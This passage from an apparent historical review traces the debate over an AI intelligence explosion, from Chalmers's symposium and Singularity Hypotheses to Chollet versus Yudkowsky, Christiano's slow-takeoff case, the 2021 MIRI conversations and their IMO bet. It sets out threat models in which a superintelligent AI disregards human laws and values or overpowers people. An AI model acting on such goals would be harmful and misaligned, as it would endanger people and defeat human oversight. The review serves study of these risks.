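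| Situational | War, an accident, or a shortage of energy or money | Possible, but energy should last for many generations of AI |
| Motivational | People or AIs choose not to build successors, or stop others from doing so | The most likely obstacle |

When he discussed the last of these with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not ban such research, because a rival country might then succeed first.

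Chalmers classed situational and motivational obstacles as defeaters, which he set aside in his conclusion. This makes the conclusion easier to defend than it looks. A critic who thinks a shortage of computing power will stop the explosion can still accept all of it, because such a shortage is a defeater. Chalmers's argument shows at most what intelligent machines could do with enough resources and the will to use them.

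### The symposium

Some of the first reactions were scornful. In an account of Chalmers's talk on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers would not define any of his grades of AI and said that few people in the room seemed impressed. The published paper defines them, but only by reference to an intelligence scale it does not specify. The blog post *The Singularity, Again* accused Pigliucci of a very poor grasp of the argument. The same post reports a better objection from a live discussion, that human intelligence may be a "bag of tricks" with no common core that could explode. Chalmers's restated argument is relevant to this objection but does not settle it. If intelligence is a bag of tricks, a machine could become much better at programming and little better at anything else, which Chalmers called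 a correlation obstacle.

A more organised exchange followed in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In *Introduction*, guest editor Awret (2012) recalled that he and Chalmers planned it at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. They asked philosophers, AI researchers, futurists and science-fiction writers for commentaries, and received enough to fill two issues.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted 26 articles and roughly classed four as wholly supportive of the singularity, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholly sceptical. Sceptics wrote about 38% of the articles but had filled only 9% of the speaking slots at the Singularity Summits, even on a generous count. Chalmers thought only three of the seven who were wholly sceptical had engaged with his premises in detail: McDermott, the logician Selmer Bringsjord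 and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky.

McDermott argued that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the last, approaches a limit and never reaches superintelligence. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition, since each AI in his series must beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. His logic was right, but defining such a series does not show that one can exist. Chalmers acknowledged that critics could still question whether one can, but said that McDermott had given no reason to doubt it. McDermott also denied that any method could be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed an extendible method only for the small step from human-level AI to something slightly better, and that he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods after that.

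McDermott also argued from the conjecture that P≠NP, which implies that for some problems no program can find solutions quickly, even though programs can check them quickly. If this is true, he argued, there is no extendible method. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon replied that McDermott had set too high a standard by requiring each improved program to solve a whole class of very hard problems efficiently. They said an intelligence explosion needs only programs that far outperform people. Muehlhauser sent this reply to McDermott and reported that McDermott agreed with it. Few critics in this dispute have accepted an advocate's answer so plainly, though McDermott had other objections that the reply did not address.

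Bringsjord used the theory of computation to attack the argument. Ordinary computers all belong to one class, and in theory a more powerful class of machine could solve problems that none of them can. No machine in the ordinary class can create one in the higher class, so Bringsjord concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that superintelligence does not require the higher class. Even if human brains are no more powerful than ordinary computers in this sense, the ordinary class includes mice, apes and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of it. This defeats Bringsjord's objection, because he and Chalmers meant different things by "intelligence".

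Chalmers wrote that the truth of the proportionality thesis might decide the whole question, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. Yet according to Awret's introduction, one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, had argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. Aleksander thought that people would not, in the foreseeable future, build machines that design as well as they do. In his reply, Chalmers answered Aleksander's claims that human-level AI is a long way off and that building it would require complete knowledge of how our own minds work, but he did not mention the point about diminishing returns. Aleksander may have made that point only in passing, but it was the objection Chalmers said he had been hoping for, and the philosopher David Thorstad later developed it at length.

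Chalmers did give some ground on his argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom, who were sympathetic to the singularity, pointed out that our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks the question must be living on such a planet. Plotnitsky, a sceptic, had separately worried that evolution might be too complex to imitate. Chalmers concluded that the evolutionary argument should be secondary to the argument from brain simulation.

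He also admitted that he had no "knockdown argument" that superintelligence is possible. As a fallback, he imagined a being only slightly more intelligent than people that could do in one second what the scientists of the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would be formidable, but the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have sped up that work to the same degree.

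Chalmers even raised an objection himself, based on a remark by a teacher in one of his audiences. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" who taught better than any existing teacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, partly because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers said a defender of the intelligence explosion could argue that designing AI is different, but he did not claim to have shown that it is.

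### A book with the replies printed in it

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, brought researchers together to discuss the singularity at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, in Barcelona in 2009 and in Munich in 2010. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) recalled that the participants came away thinking no proper debate had yet taken place. So in 2010 he and three colleagues asked prominent experts with opposing views to write essays that addressed one another. He said they had invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject.

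The result was a 2013 book by Eden, Moor and colleagues, *Singularity Hypotheses*. It has 19 essays after the introduction, 17 of them followed by at least one short reply from someone else. The last six essays are in a section called "Skepticism". One is the report of Eric Horvitz's 2009 panel, whose doubts Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about on LessWrong. Vinge, a singularity advocate, wrote a reply to it.

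The sceptics' six essays drew nine replies, while the other thirteen drew twelve. Advocates wrote most of the nine, including three by Vinge, one by Kurzweil and one by Yudkowsky, so a sceptic's essay was usually followed by an advocate's reply. Advocates seem to have been eager to answer their critics, though the numbers may also reflect whom the editors asked.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote the first essay, on the evidence for an intelligence explosion. While it was still under peer review, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong's readers for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. The two discussed when human-level AI might arrive and how likely it was. They then argued that such machines could outdo people at science, manufacturing and strategy, and would not need to bargain with them. A machine that wasn't specifically programmed to preserve what people value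 might destroy those things as a side effect of pursuing something else. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore preferred AI with a transparent design and a clearly defined goal, and wanted progress to slow until researchers knew how to build it.

Hanson's reply runs to two pages, compared with the essay's 26. He quoted the essay's warning but replaced "machines" with "descendants", to show that it would read just as well as a complaint about the young. He argued that human power has grown faster and faster over history and that values have changed more quickly as a result, so each generation lives to see more powerful successors whose values it dislikes. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson compared people who want complete control over their successors' values to political totalitarians. He doubted that the plan would work and worried about the power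 someone would need to enforce it, but he conceded that it deserved to be among the options.

The editors chose Hanson, one of the best-informed critics of a sudden takeoff, to answer the book's main essay on the subject. His two-page reply makes an original criticism of what Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to do about AI, but it does not challenge the idea of an intelligence explosion. Hanson said that the timing and likelihood of AI were mostly irrelevant to his point.

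Muehlhauser and Salamon had no room in the book for a rejoinder, but others answered for them when a LessWrong member reprinted Hanson's reply in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. The member argued that a computer virus can also be called a "descendant", but nobody thinks we should treat it like a child, so Hanson needed to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. A reader added that new generations of humans do not usually have both the power and the desire to exterminate their elders.

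Chalmers had faced much the same argument in the symposium, where Hanson proposed handling the conflict with legal contracts. Chalmers replied that people might have nothing to offer a far more powerful AI, and that the AI might have no reason to respect their laws. These answers are convincing if AI overtakes people suddenly and by a wide margin, but weaker if it does so gradually, as Hanson expected, so the disagreement about values depended on the one about takeoff.

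Muehlhauser still respected Hanson after the comparison with totalitarians. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) called him one of the most informed critics of a local intelligence explosion and reprinted his latest case against it.

### The comparison with religion

Two essays in the sceptics' section asked whether belief in the singularity is a kind of faith. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argued that believers have neither a sound argument nor evidence from observation. They called these believers fideists, people who believe on faith alone, and noted that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as wishful thinking. The computer scientist Paul Bello co-authored the version in the book. In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the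 hope that people could outlive their bodies as software with religious teachings about resurrection.

Scholars of religion have made a related case about the stories advocates tell. As Geraci and Robinson explain, Robert Geraci argued in a 2010 book that Moravec and Kurzweil borrow the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The anthropologist Beth Singler found that the communities she studied, which aim to perfect human reason and deride religion, still return to religious themes.

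Like Horgan's comparison with religion, these parallels bear more on why people find the singularity attractive than on whether it will happen. The Bringsjords' charge is more serious because it concerns evidence, but it fits some advocates much better than others. Chalmers had published an argument with explicit premises, named the weakest one and put his confidence in human-level AI this century at over one half. If his argument fails, he made a mistake in reasoning, which is different from believing on faith. The charge fits people who call the singularity inevitable better, since neither Chalmers's argument nor the evidence of the time could justify that much confidence.

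In the book, Vinge and Michael Anissimov, another advocate, replied to the Bringsjords and Bello. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, replied to Proudfoot. Chalmers had counted Heylighen among the outright sceptics in his own symposium.

### Eden's conclusions in 2016

Three years after the book appeared, Eden wrote *The Singularity Controversy* to tell policymakers what he and his colleagues had learned. He called the short replies a "crucial contribution to the debate", but none of his eight conclusions discusses any of them. His stated purpose was to refute the "fallacies" that people used to dismiss concern about AI.

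Most of the fallacies come from newspapers and films. Eden explained that serious writers do not expect a robot uprising like the one in *Terminator*. They fear that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, much as farmers keep pigs in cramped cages for bacon, not out of hatred. The correction is fair, and policymakers who had read the headlines may have needed it, but newspapers and films are weak opponents, and Eden had published much stronger ones. He named Proudfoot's essay and the Bringsjords' in a single sentence, answered neither, and went straight on to people who mocked the singularity as the "rapture of the nerds". None of his conclusions or open questions concerns whether improvements get harder to find.

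Eden treated one sceptic, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, more generously. Chaisson had argued in the book that the rate at which energy flows through a given mass has risen throughout the evolution of galaxies, living things and machines. He agreed that progress is accelerating and that superintelligence may well arrive, but thought it would be one more step in a very long series, no more important than earlier ones. Eden called this a powerful counterargument. It was also easy for him to accept, because Chaisson disputed only whether superintelligence would be a break in history.

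Eden reported that nobody at the conference meetings had argued for ignoring the risks of AI, and he described the apparent dispute among experts as largely an illusion. The meetings were poor evidence for that conclusion. Researchers who think a subject is worthless rarely travel to a meeting about it, and inviting everyone who has studied the singularity leaves out most of those who decided it was not worth studying. Participants who agreed that the risks deserved attention could also disagree about how likely they were. Hanson, for one, wanted somebody to work on AI risk but thought a sudden takeover by one AI very unlikely.

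The exchange seems to have changed the editors' view of what the singularity is more than whether it will happen. Eden at first doubted that the term was coherent. By 2016 he defined it by acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and he accepted that some versions were implausible or incoherent. He also listed as an open question whether anyone can prove that AI is becoming more intelligent, a point critics such as Allen had pressed. But he and his co-editors had already called the argument from accelerating technology "powerful" in their introduction to the book, and in 2016 Eden still thought AI might pose a grave danger.

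He had some reason to be defensive, because critics had often denied there was anything to debate. An American think tank had called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for warning about AI. Even in Chalmers's symposium, McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested people should not spend much time on the singularity. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important, and Dennett was more worried about our dependence on the internet. Dennett also offered seven psychological explanations for Chalmers's views on consciousness, including faith and fame. Chalmers called these explanations hopeless, and said he liked engaging with counterarguments as long as they did not assume their own conclusion. On priorities, he replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people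 think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to work on the internet and millions on the environment.

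## 2014 to 2022: Replies to outside sceptics and doubts among the advocates

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014 and brought the intelligence explosion to a much larger audience. That December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "would take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak issued similar warnings. Most people who built AI systems had so far stayed out of the discussion. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought this was partly because many advocates came from outside the field, and partly because the singularity had become associated with life extension and transhumanism. He regretted the neglect and was one of several AI researchers who now began to object in public.

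### Walsh's arguments

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their intelligence would then run away exponentially, and he gave six reasons:

- Speed alone does not make anything more intelligent. A dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess.
- Human intelligence is one point on a scale that starts with cockroaches, and nothing marks it as the point where growth takes off.
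- Being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it.
- Returns may diminish. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, a system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence.
- Intelligence may have a ceiling, like the one that seems to limit human social groups to between 100 and 250 people.
- Some problems are so hard that even exponentially growing power is no match for them.

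Most of these arguments were familiar. Chalmers had himself used a halving series to show how an explosion could fail, and Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered McDermott that a machine can far outperform people without solving the hardest problems efficiently. The distinction between doing a task and improving at it was newer, and Walsh rated it among the strongest arguments. For example, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had made machines much better at recognising speech, but no speech recogniser had improved deep learning.

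That was true, but Good had imagined a machine whose task is to design machines. A machine that does this well improves the learning algorithm as part of its work. How far it gets depends on how hard better algorithms are to find, and on this point Walsh said only that progress had been neither rapid nor easy.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further than Walsh in his November 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that the essay had "profoundly annoyed" him, and his complaint led another computer scientist, Boaz (2017), to read it and respond in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*. Chollet said on Twitter that the only opposition he had met was "braindead arguments and insults".

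In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky praised Chollet for mostly keeping to the substance, then quoted Chollet's essay at length and answered it passage by passage. He said he would judge only whether Chollet's arguments were valid, and would not try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. He wrote that humans are good at being human in the same way that an octopus is good at being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied, using coin tosses as his example, that no method of prediction beats guessing if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, but that the real world has patterns, and some methods can learn more of them than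 others. Under a rule due to Laplace, the chance of another head after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works perfectly for one particular coin. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, and will notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, which Laplace's rule can't detect.

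This fully answers the objection based on the theorem, because nobody claims that an AI would outperform people in a world without patterns. It doesn't settle how much experience an AI would need to become good at something that matters.

Chollet next argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human company never acquire language, he said, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have achieved little by modern standards. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.

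Yudkowsky replied that human beings differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds, so the cleverest person's achievements are weak evidence of what a machine could do. He proposed testing any argument of this kind by asking whether it would also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have bodies and environments too, but they have not reached the Moon. The test works well against the claim that greater intelligence brings little extra power. Yudkowsky answered the claim that learning takes time by again citing AlphaGo Zero, which had needed only three days to surpass human players. He saw no sharp distinction between Go and the skills of reasoning and doing science. They differ in at least one obvious way, though, because a program can play millions of games of Go quickly and knows for certain who won each one, whereas a chemist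 or an AI developer has to run an experiment and wait for the result.

Chollet then argued that no individual AI will be able to build an AI more intelligent than itself, just as no individual person can build one more intelligent than a human, because that takes a whole civilisation working over generations. Yudkowsky pointed to a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four strong players. Large groups of humans pool their thinking badly, so a single mind doesn't need the brainpower of a thousand people to beat them. The match refutes the general rule that an individual can't outperform a large group, although chess may favour the individual. A chess player has to hold one position in mind, whereas AI researchers can divide their work into many experiments and run them in parallel.

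Chollet also claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky's answer was at its best here because he made the disagreement specific with numbers, though they were guesses. He guessed that running AI researchers a thousand times faster, without giving them faster computers, might speed up progress fiftyfold. Making the computers a thousand times faster, but not the researchers, would speed it up at most fivefold, he thought. If the effect is the same at every scale, doubling the researchers' speed would raise the pace of progress by about 48%, and doubling the computers' speed would raise it by no more than 18%. Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks are real and large but denied that they cancel the whole gain.

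### Does science progress in a straight line?

The strongest part of Chollet's essay rested on an idea he had published five years earlier. Chollet (2012) observed in *The Singularity is not coming* that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He concluded that discoveries get exponentially harder, which cancels out the benefit of more scientists and better tools. Science already improves itself, since each discovery helps with the next, and he took it as the best available guide to how a self-improving AI would behave.

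To illustrate this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random value and required a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and chose the discoveries that gave them the most value. On average, the first collected 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

He then modelled an AI that works faster as its knowledge grows, but whose discoveries each add only 1/f as much knowledge as the one before, where f is a constant greater than 1. The total knowledge it can gain is then finite. If its first discovery adds K, all the later ones together add K/(f − 1), so its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress slows towards zero. The logic is sound, but the result relies on assuming a fixed factor, and its significance depends on how large that factor is. With f = 2,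 the later discoveries together add no more than the first one, but with f = 1.001 they add up to a thousand times as much. An AI that improved that far before stalling would still have gone through something like Good's explosion. Chollet acknowledged that progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. He had no data on f, and told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog.

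In 2017 Yudkowsky replied mainly by pointing to the world economy. Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period, but economic output has done roughly that for a very long time. Yudkowsky also compared the argument from limits to saying that a supernova is harmless because it isn't infinitely hot.

Both points are correct, but neither deals with Chollet's observation about science, which Yudkowsky largely conceded. He "broadly" agreed that recent science had advanced in a straight line, but put this down to bureaucracies getting in their own way, and said a proper defence of this view would be a much longer discussion. He had a good reply to Chollet's claim that the time scientists spend on training helps slow science down. Every new human has to learn a field from the beginning, whereas one AI can copy what another knows. But if discoveries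 themselves get harder, copying will not make them easier, and Yudkowsky gave no reason to prefer bureaucracy as the explanation.

The growth model from the start of the report suggests what Chollet and Yudkowsky each needed to show. When research input and results both grow steadily, r is the doubling time of the input divided by the doubling time of the results. A tenfold increase in 50 years means the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years. If a field's results doubled every 10 years over the same period, r was 1.5, and if they doubled every 30 years, r was 0.5. Results that grow in a straight line take longer and longer to double, which would rule out an explosion. But as Walsh had pointed out, a curve that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on another. Chollet judged physics by his general impression of how much better people understood it, while Yudkowsky judged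 civilisation by its income.

Chollet maintained his position in the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*. He called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but repeated that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

### A parody and a catalogue

Other advocates answered sceptics as a group. On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, claimed to prove in seven different ways that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Each proof imitates a common argument against machines that are more intelligent than humans:

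| Mock argument about size | Argument about intelligence that it resembles |
|---|---|
| Biologists don't fully understand how people grow, so nobody can build anything bigger | Nobody understands the brain, so nobody can build a better one |
| "Human-level largeness" could mean height, weight or volume | "Human-level intelligence" has no clear meaning |
| People can already be any size, by standing on chairs or on one another | Human intelligence is already universal |
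| Evolution gave people a fear of large things, so the belief in large machines is false | Fear of AI comes from human psychology |
| A machine and a human together are always larger than the machine | People working with AI will always beat AI alone |
| No machine can be "larger than life" | No machine can be conscious |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem forbid it | Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem forbid it |

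The joke is effective because each argument, if it worked, would prove something absurd. Yudkowsky's test with chimpanzees uses the same method, which would also have exposed flaws in some of what Chollet wrote about general intelligence. Garfinkel and colleagues also explained in a footnote that many people who worry about such machines readily accept that the machines are unlikely to arrive soon, but think the risk is worth preparing for anyway.

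"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" made fun of people who say that machines can't surpass humans in intelligence, by giving seven mock arguments that machines can't surpass humans in size. Walsh was not one of those people. Size is also a poor analogy for the intelligence explosion, because a large crane doesn't build a larger one. None of the seven arguments is about diminishing returns, bottlenecks or slow experiments. Scott Alexander revived the joke in 2026.

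In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted sceptics' objections into types, including those about priorities, technology and ethics, and compared them with other kinds of scientific scepticism. He attributed disbelief to some sceptics' failure to read the relevant work, to others' conflict of interest because their salaries and reputations depended on building AI, and to the ordinary biases that lead people to discount unfamiliar dangers. He ended by suggesting ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers.

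A catalogue like this helps readers find the objections, and each of its explanations is probably true of somebody, but none of them helps to decide whether an objection is correct. A researcher whose salary depends on AI may still be right about how quickly returns diminish, and people who study AI risk for a living have an interest in the danger being real. The fourth joke in the table relies on the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from an account of why people hold it. Yampolskiy listed arguments as well as motives, but he set out to reduce scepticism, which presupposes that the sceptics are wrong. Many entries in the list that Muehlhauser compiled in 2011 were weak, but each objection came with a reply, so readers could see when the reply was no good.

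### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

The criticism that changed the most minds came from Christiano (2018), who expected AI to transform the world and feared the outcome. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one. He argued that this earlier AI will already have enormous effects.

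Christiano defined a slow takeoff in measurable terms, as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the recent 3% or 4%, so "slow" was a relative term. One reader complained that it brought to mind robots living alongside people for decades, whereas Christiano expected a few years of extraordinary change. He also thought AI would affect the world sooner than believers in a fast takeoff supposed, because weaker systems would matter so much.

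He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. If one AI could reach superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have got there first.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used since 2008, seemed to contradict this, since a modest change in the brain had brought an immense gain in power. Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build technology, so a gradual change in fitness could cause a sudden jump in that ability. AI developers, he argued, try to make their systems useful and keep measuring how useful they are, so they would notice and exploit any partial success.

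In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post that accompanied the essay, Christiano wrote that he did not really understand the fast view. He told commenters that he had published the post partly to get somebody to explain it, and that many people seemed to hold it for wildly different reasons. He told one commenter that he would change his mind a good deal if sudden improvements in the basic efficiency of an algorithm commonly had large economic effects, and that even one example would shift him a little. The commenter had seen such a jump in his own research but doubted that it was big enough to count.

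### Garfinkel turns to the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, the first author of the parody, soon began to re-examine his own side's arguments, first in a 2018 talk called *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?* and then in a long 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that the arguments that had persuaded many effective altruists to work on AI, mainly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, had received too little scrutiny for the amount of money and talent that now depended on them.

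He doubted the "brain in a box" picture, in which the world looks much as it does today until a single, very capable general AI appears. He thought some of the reasoning relied on loose ideas such as "optimisation power", and that the famous thought experiments about badly chosen goals did not closely resemble how developers train real systems. He still considered the risks of AI worth working on.

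Hanson, Karnofsky and McDermott had all examined parts of the case before Garfinkel said it had received too little scrutiny. But they had written their main critiques before *Superintelligence* appeared, and his point was about the much larger group of people who had since changed careers or given money. To its credit, 80,000 Hours published several hours of doubts about the reasons for this work after urging readers towards it.

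### The conversations of 2021

Yudkowsky did not answer Christiano's essay in full until September 2021, when he commented on it section by section in an online chat. The two then argued for about two hours, and MIRI published the transcript, including the insults.

Yudkowsky protested that Christiano had misdescribed his view. He did not expect growth to leap to 3,000% a year. His main forecast was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought regulations and institutions would stop early AI from having much effect on the economy, so economic statistics would give no warning.

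Yudkowsky's central objection was that having nearly all of a technology need not produce nearly all of its effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's impact, and that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had carried 10% as many transactions. He called Christiano's confidence in smooth progress an argument from ignorance, because Christiano had explained why the jump from chimpanzees to humans might not apply to AI and then gone back to assuming smoothness. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to specify the curve connecting investment, intelligence and impact, as he himself had tried to do in 2013.

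He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, as he had in his 2013 report. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, and grows without limit if each produces 1.001. Similarly, he argued, a tiny difference in design can separate a mediocre self-improver from a great one.

The example supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky allowed. Suppose that each unit of progress helps AI to produce k further units. While k is below 1, one unit of human research leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) units in total. That is 2 units when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. An AI just short of the threshold at k = 1 would therefore multiply the work of human researchers many times over, and people would notice. The amount of warning depends on how long k stays just below 1. Christiano is right about the warning if k takes five years to rise from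 0.9 to 1, and Yudkowsky is right if it takes a week. Neither had evidence about how long it would take. Yudkowsky suggested a month, or perhaps an hour, by scaling down human history.

Christiano also argued that AI would at some stage double the speed of AI research as a whole. He asked why it should overtake human researchers only when its abilities were doubling every ten seconds, and not earlier, when they were doubling about once a year. Yudkowsky answered that he lived "in a mental world full of weird prototypes" and was not sure he could translate the question. He later replied more concretely that important inventions often come from an area most investors have ignored, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. Heavy spending on AI in general, he argued, would therefore not ensure that anyone had developed weaker versions of the particular design that mattered.

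The tone was worse than in the reply to Chollet. Yudkowsky wrote about "an infinite well" of slow-takeoff essays and about the people they fooled. He admitted that he was tired, had lost a lot of hope and no longer had the energy for calm arguments. Christiano called Yudkowsky's models "bonkers". The two men still kept answering each other for months.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, questioned the more basic idea that recursive self-improvement was a sound abstraction to apply to the real world, or at least thought it much messier than Yudkowsky believed, according to the reader's notes in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*. In another published chat, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether the language model GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view, since it had become useful by memorising shallow patterns on a huge scale. Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for a similar view,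 which he associated with Dario Amodei. In a conversation mainly with Christiano that October, Yudkowsky also volunteered a finding as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he said that a new game-playing program refuted Christiano's position, if the reports about it were true.

MIRI invited public questions after the series ended. In the discussion thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a regular called Vaniver responded to Ngo's view that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible but did not seem compelling enough.

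### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted a bet because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had surprised people with Christiano's views. He argued that anyone who claims that kind of credit has to say beforehand what they expect. The two spent much of that September night looking for something to bet on.

They began with Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its income every year. Yudkowsky said that he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a huge leap in two. He offered to bet that Codex would not follow Christiano's curve, but Christiano thought such a bet unworkable. Christiano then suggested betting that world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended the world. Yudkowsky considered this unlikely, but he could not have collected his winnings,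 because the bet would be settled in his favour only after AI had killed everyone.

Christiano also predicted that competitors would reduce Nvidia's large markup on its chips and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted he had lost the same bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. Yudkowsky declined to predict the opposite, so he gained no credit when Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world.

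The difficulty was partly real. Their forecasts differed most about the final months before superintelligence and much less about the next few years. But this also meant that Yudkowsky's theory ruled out very little that anyone could observe in time, as Hanson had complained in 2008.

They found a bet that November. Early in 2022, Christiano set out their predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and 8% that one would reach gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold-level ability by the end of 2025 above 16%. The stake was one "bit" of credibility. If an event happens and one forecaster had given it twice the probability that the other did, the evidence favours him by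 two to one, which is one bit. Had no AI reached gold, Christiano would have gained only about 0.13 bits, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome is not much more than 84%.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. Each company's system had solved all six problems except the hardest. Yudkowsky had won, but the victory was small because he had also thought the result improbable. It also concerned only how soon AI would become good at mathematics, not whether it would improve itself. A later post is titled *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*. If that is right, a smooth trend of the kind Christiano trusted would have forecast the result better than he did. Christiano had said before the contest that success might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

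### Soares defends the emphasis on self-improvement

By 2022 people at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy were asking why MIRI had given so much attention to recursive self-improvement. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, and his colleague Rob Bensinger answered them in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They explained that in about 2008 most people either ignored general AI or believed that it could never far exceed human abilities, and self-improvement was a simple argument that it could. They wrote that the argument's conclusion was that sufficiently intelligent AI would soon far surpass humans, not that people should expect a "seed AI", a small program that understands and rewrites its own code.

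Soares conceded that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go, and that it deserved to lose credit to people such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had seen it earlier. In January 2015 Soares had put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to general AI at between 10% and 40%. He now thought that developers might stumble into building an AI capable of extraordinary things before it had improved itself much.

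A reader who reviewed the post disputed its history, writing that the Singularity Institute had talked about seed AI because it planned to build one, and citing the institute's website from about 2006. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The reader was right, since Yudkowsky had told the Extropians in 1998 that he expected to build such a machine himself, and much of his case against Hanson concerned what would happen when an AI could rewrite all of its own code.

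Soares and Bensinger also gave up more of the argument than they acknowledged. They said that DeepMind's game-playing programs had vindicated it by beating human players, but the programs did so without redesigning themselves. They now defended the conclusion that AI would eventually far exceed human abilities, which several critics, including Walsh and Hanson, had never denied.

### Which forecast lost support

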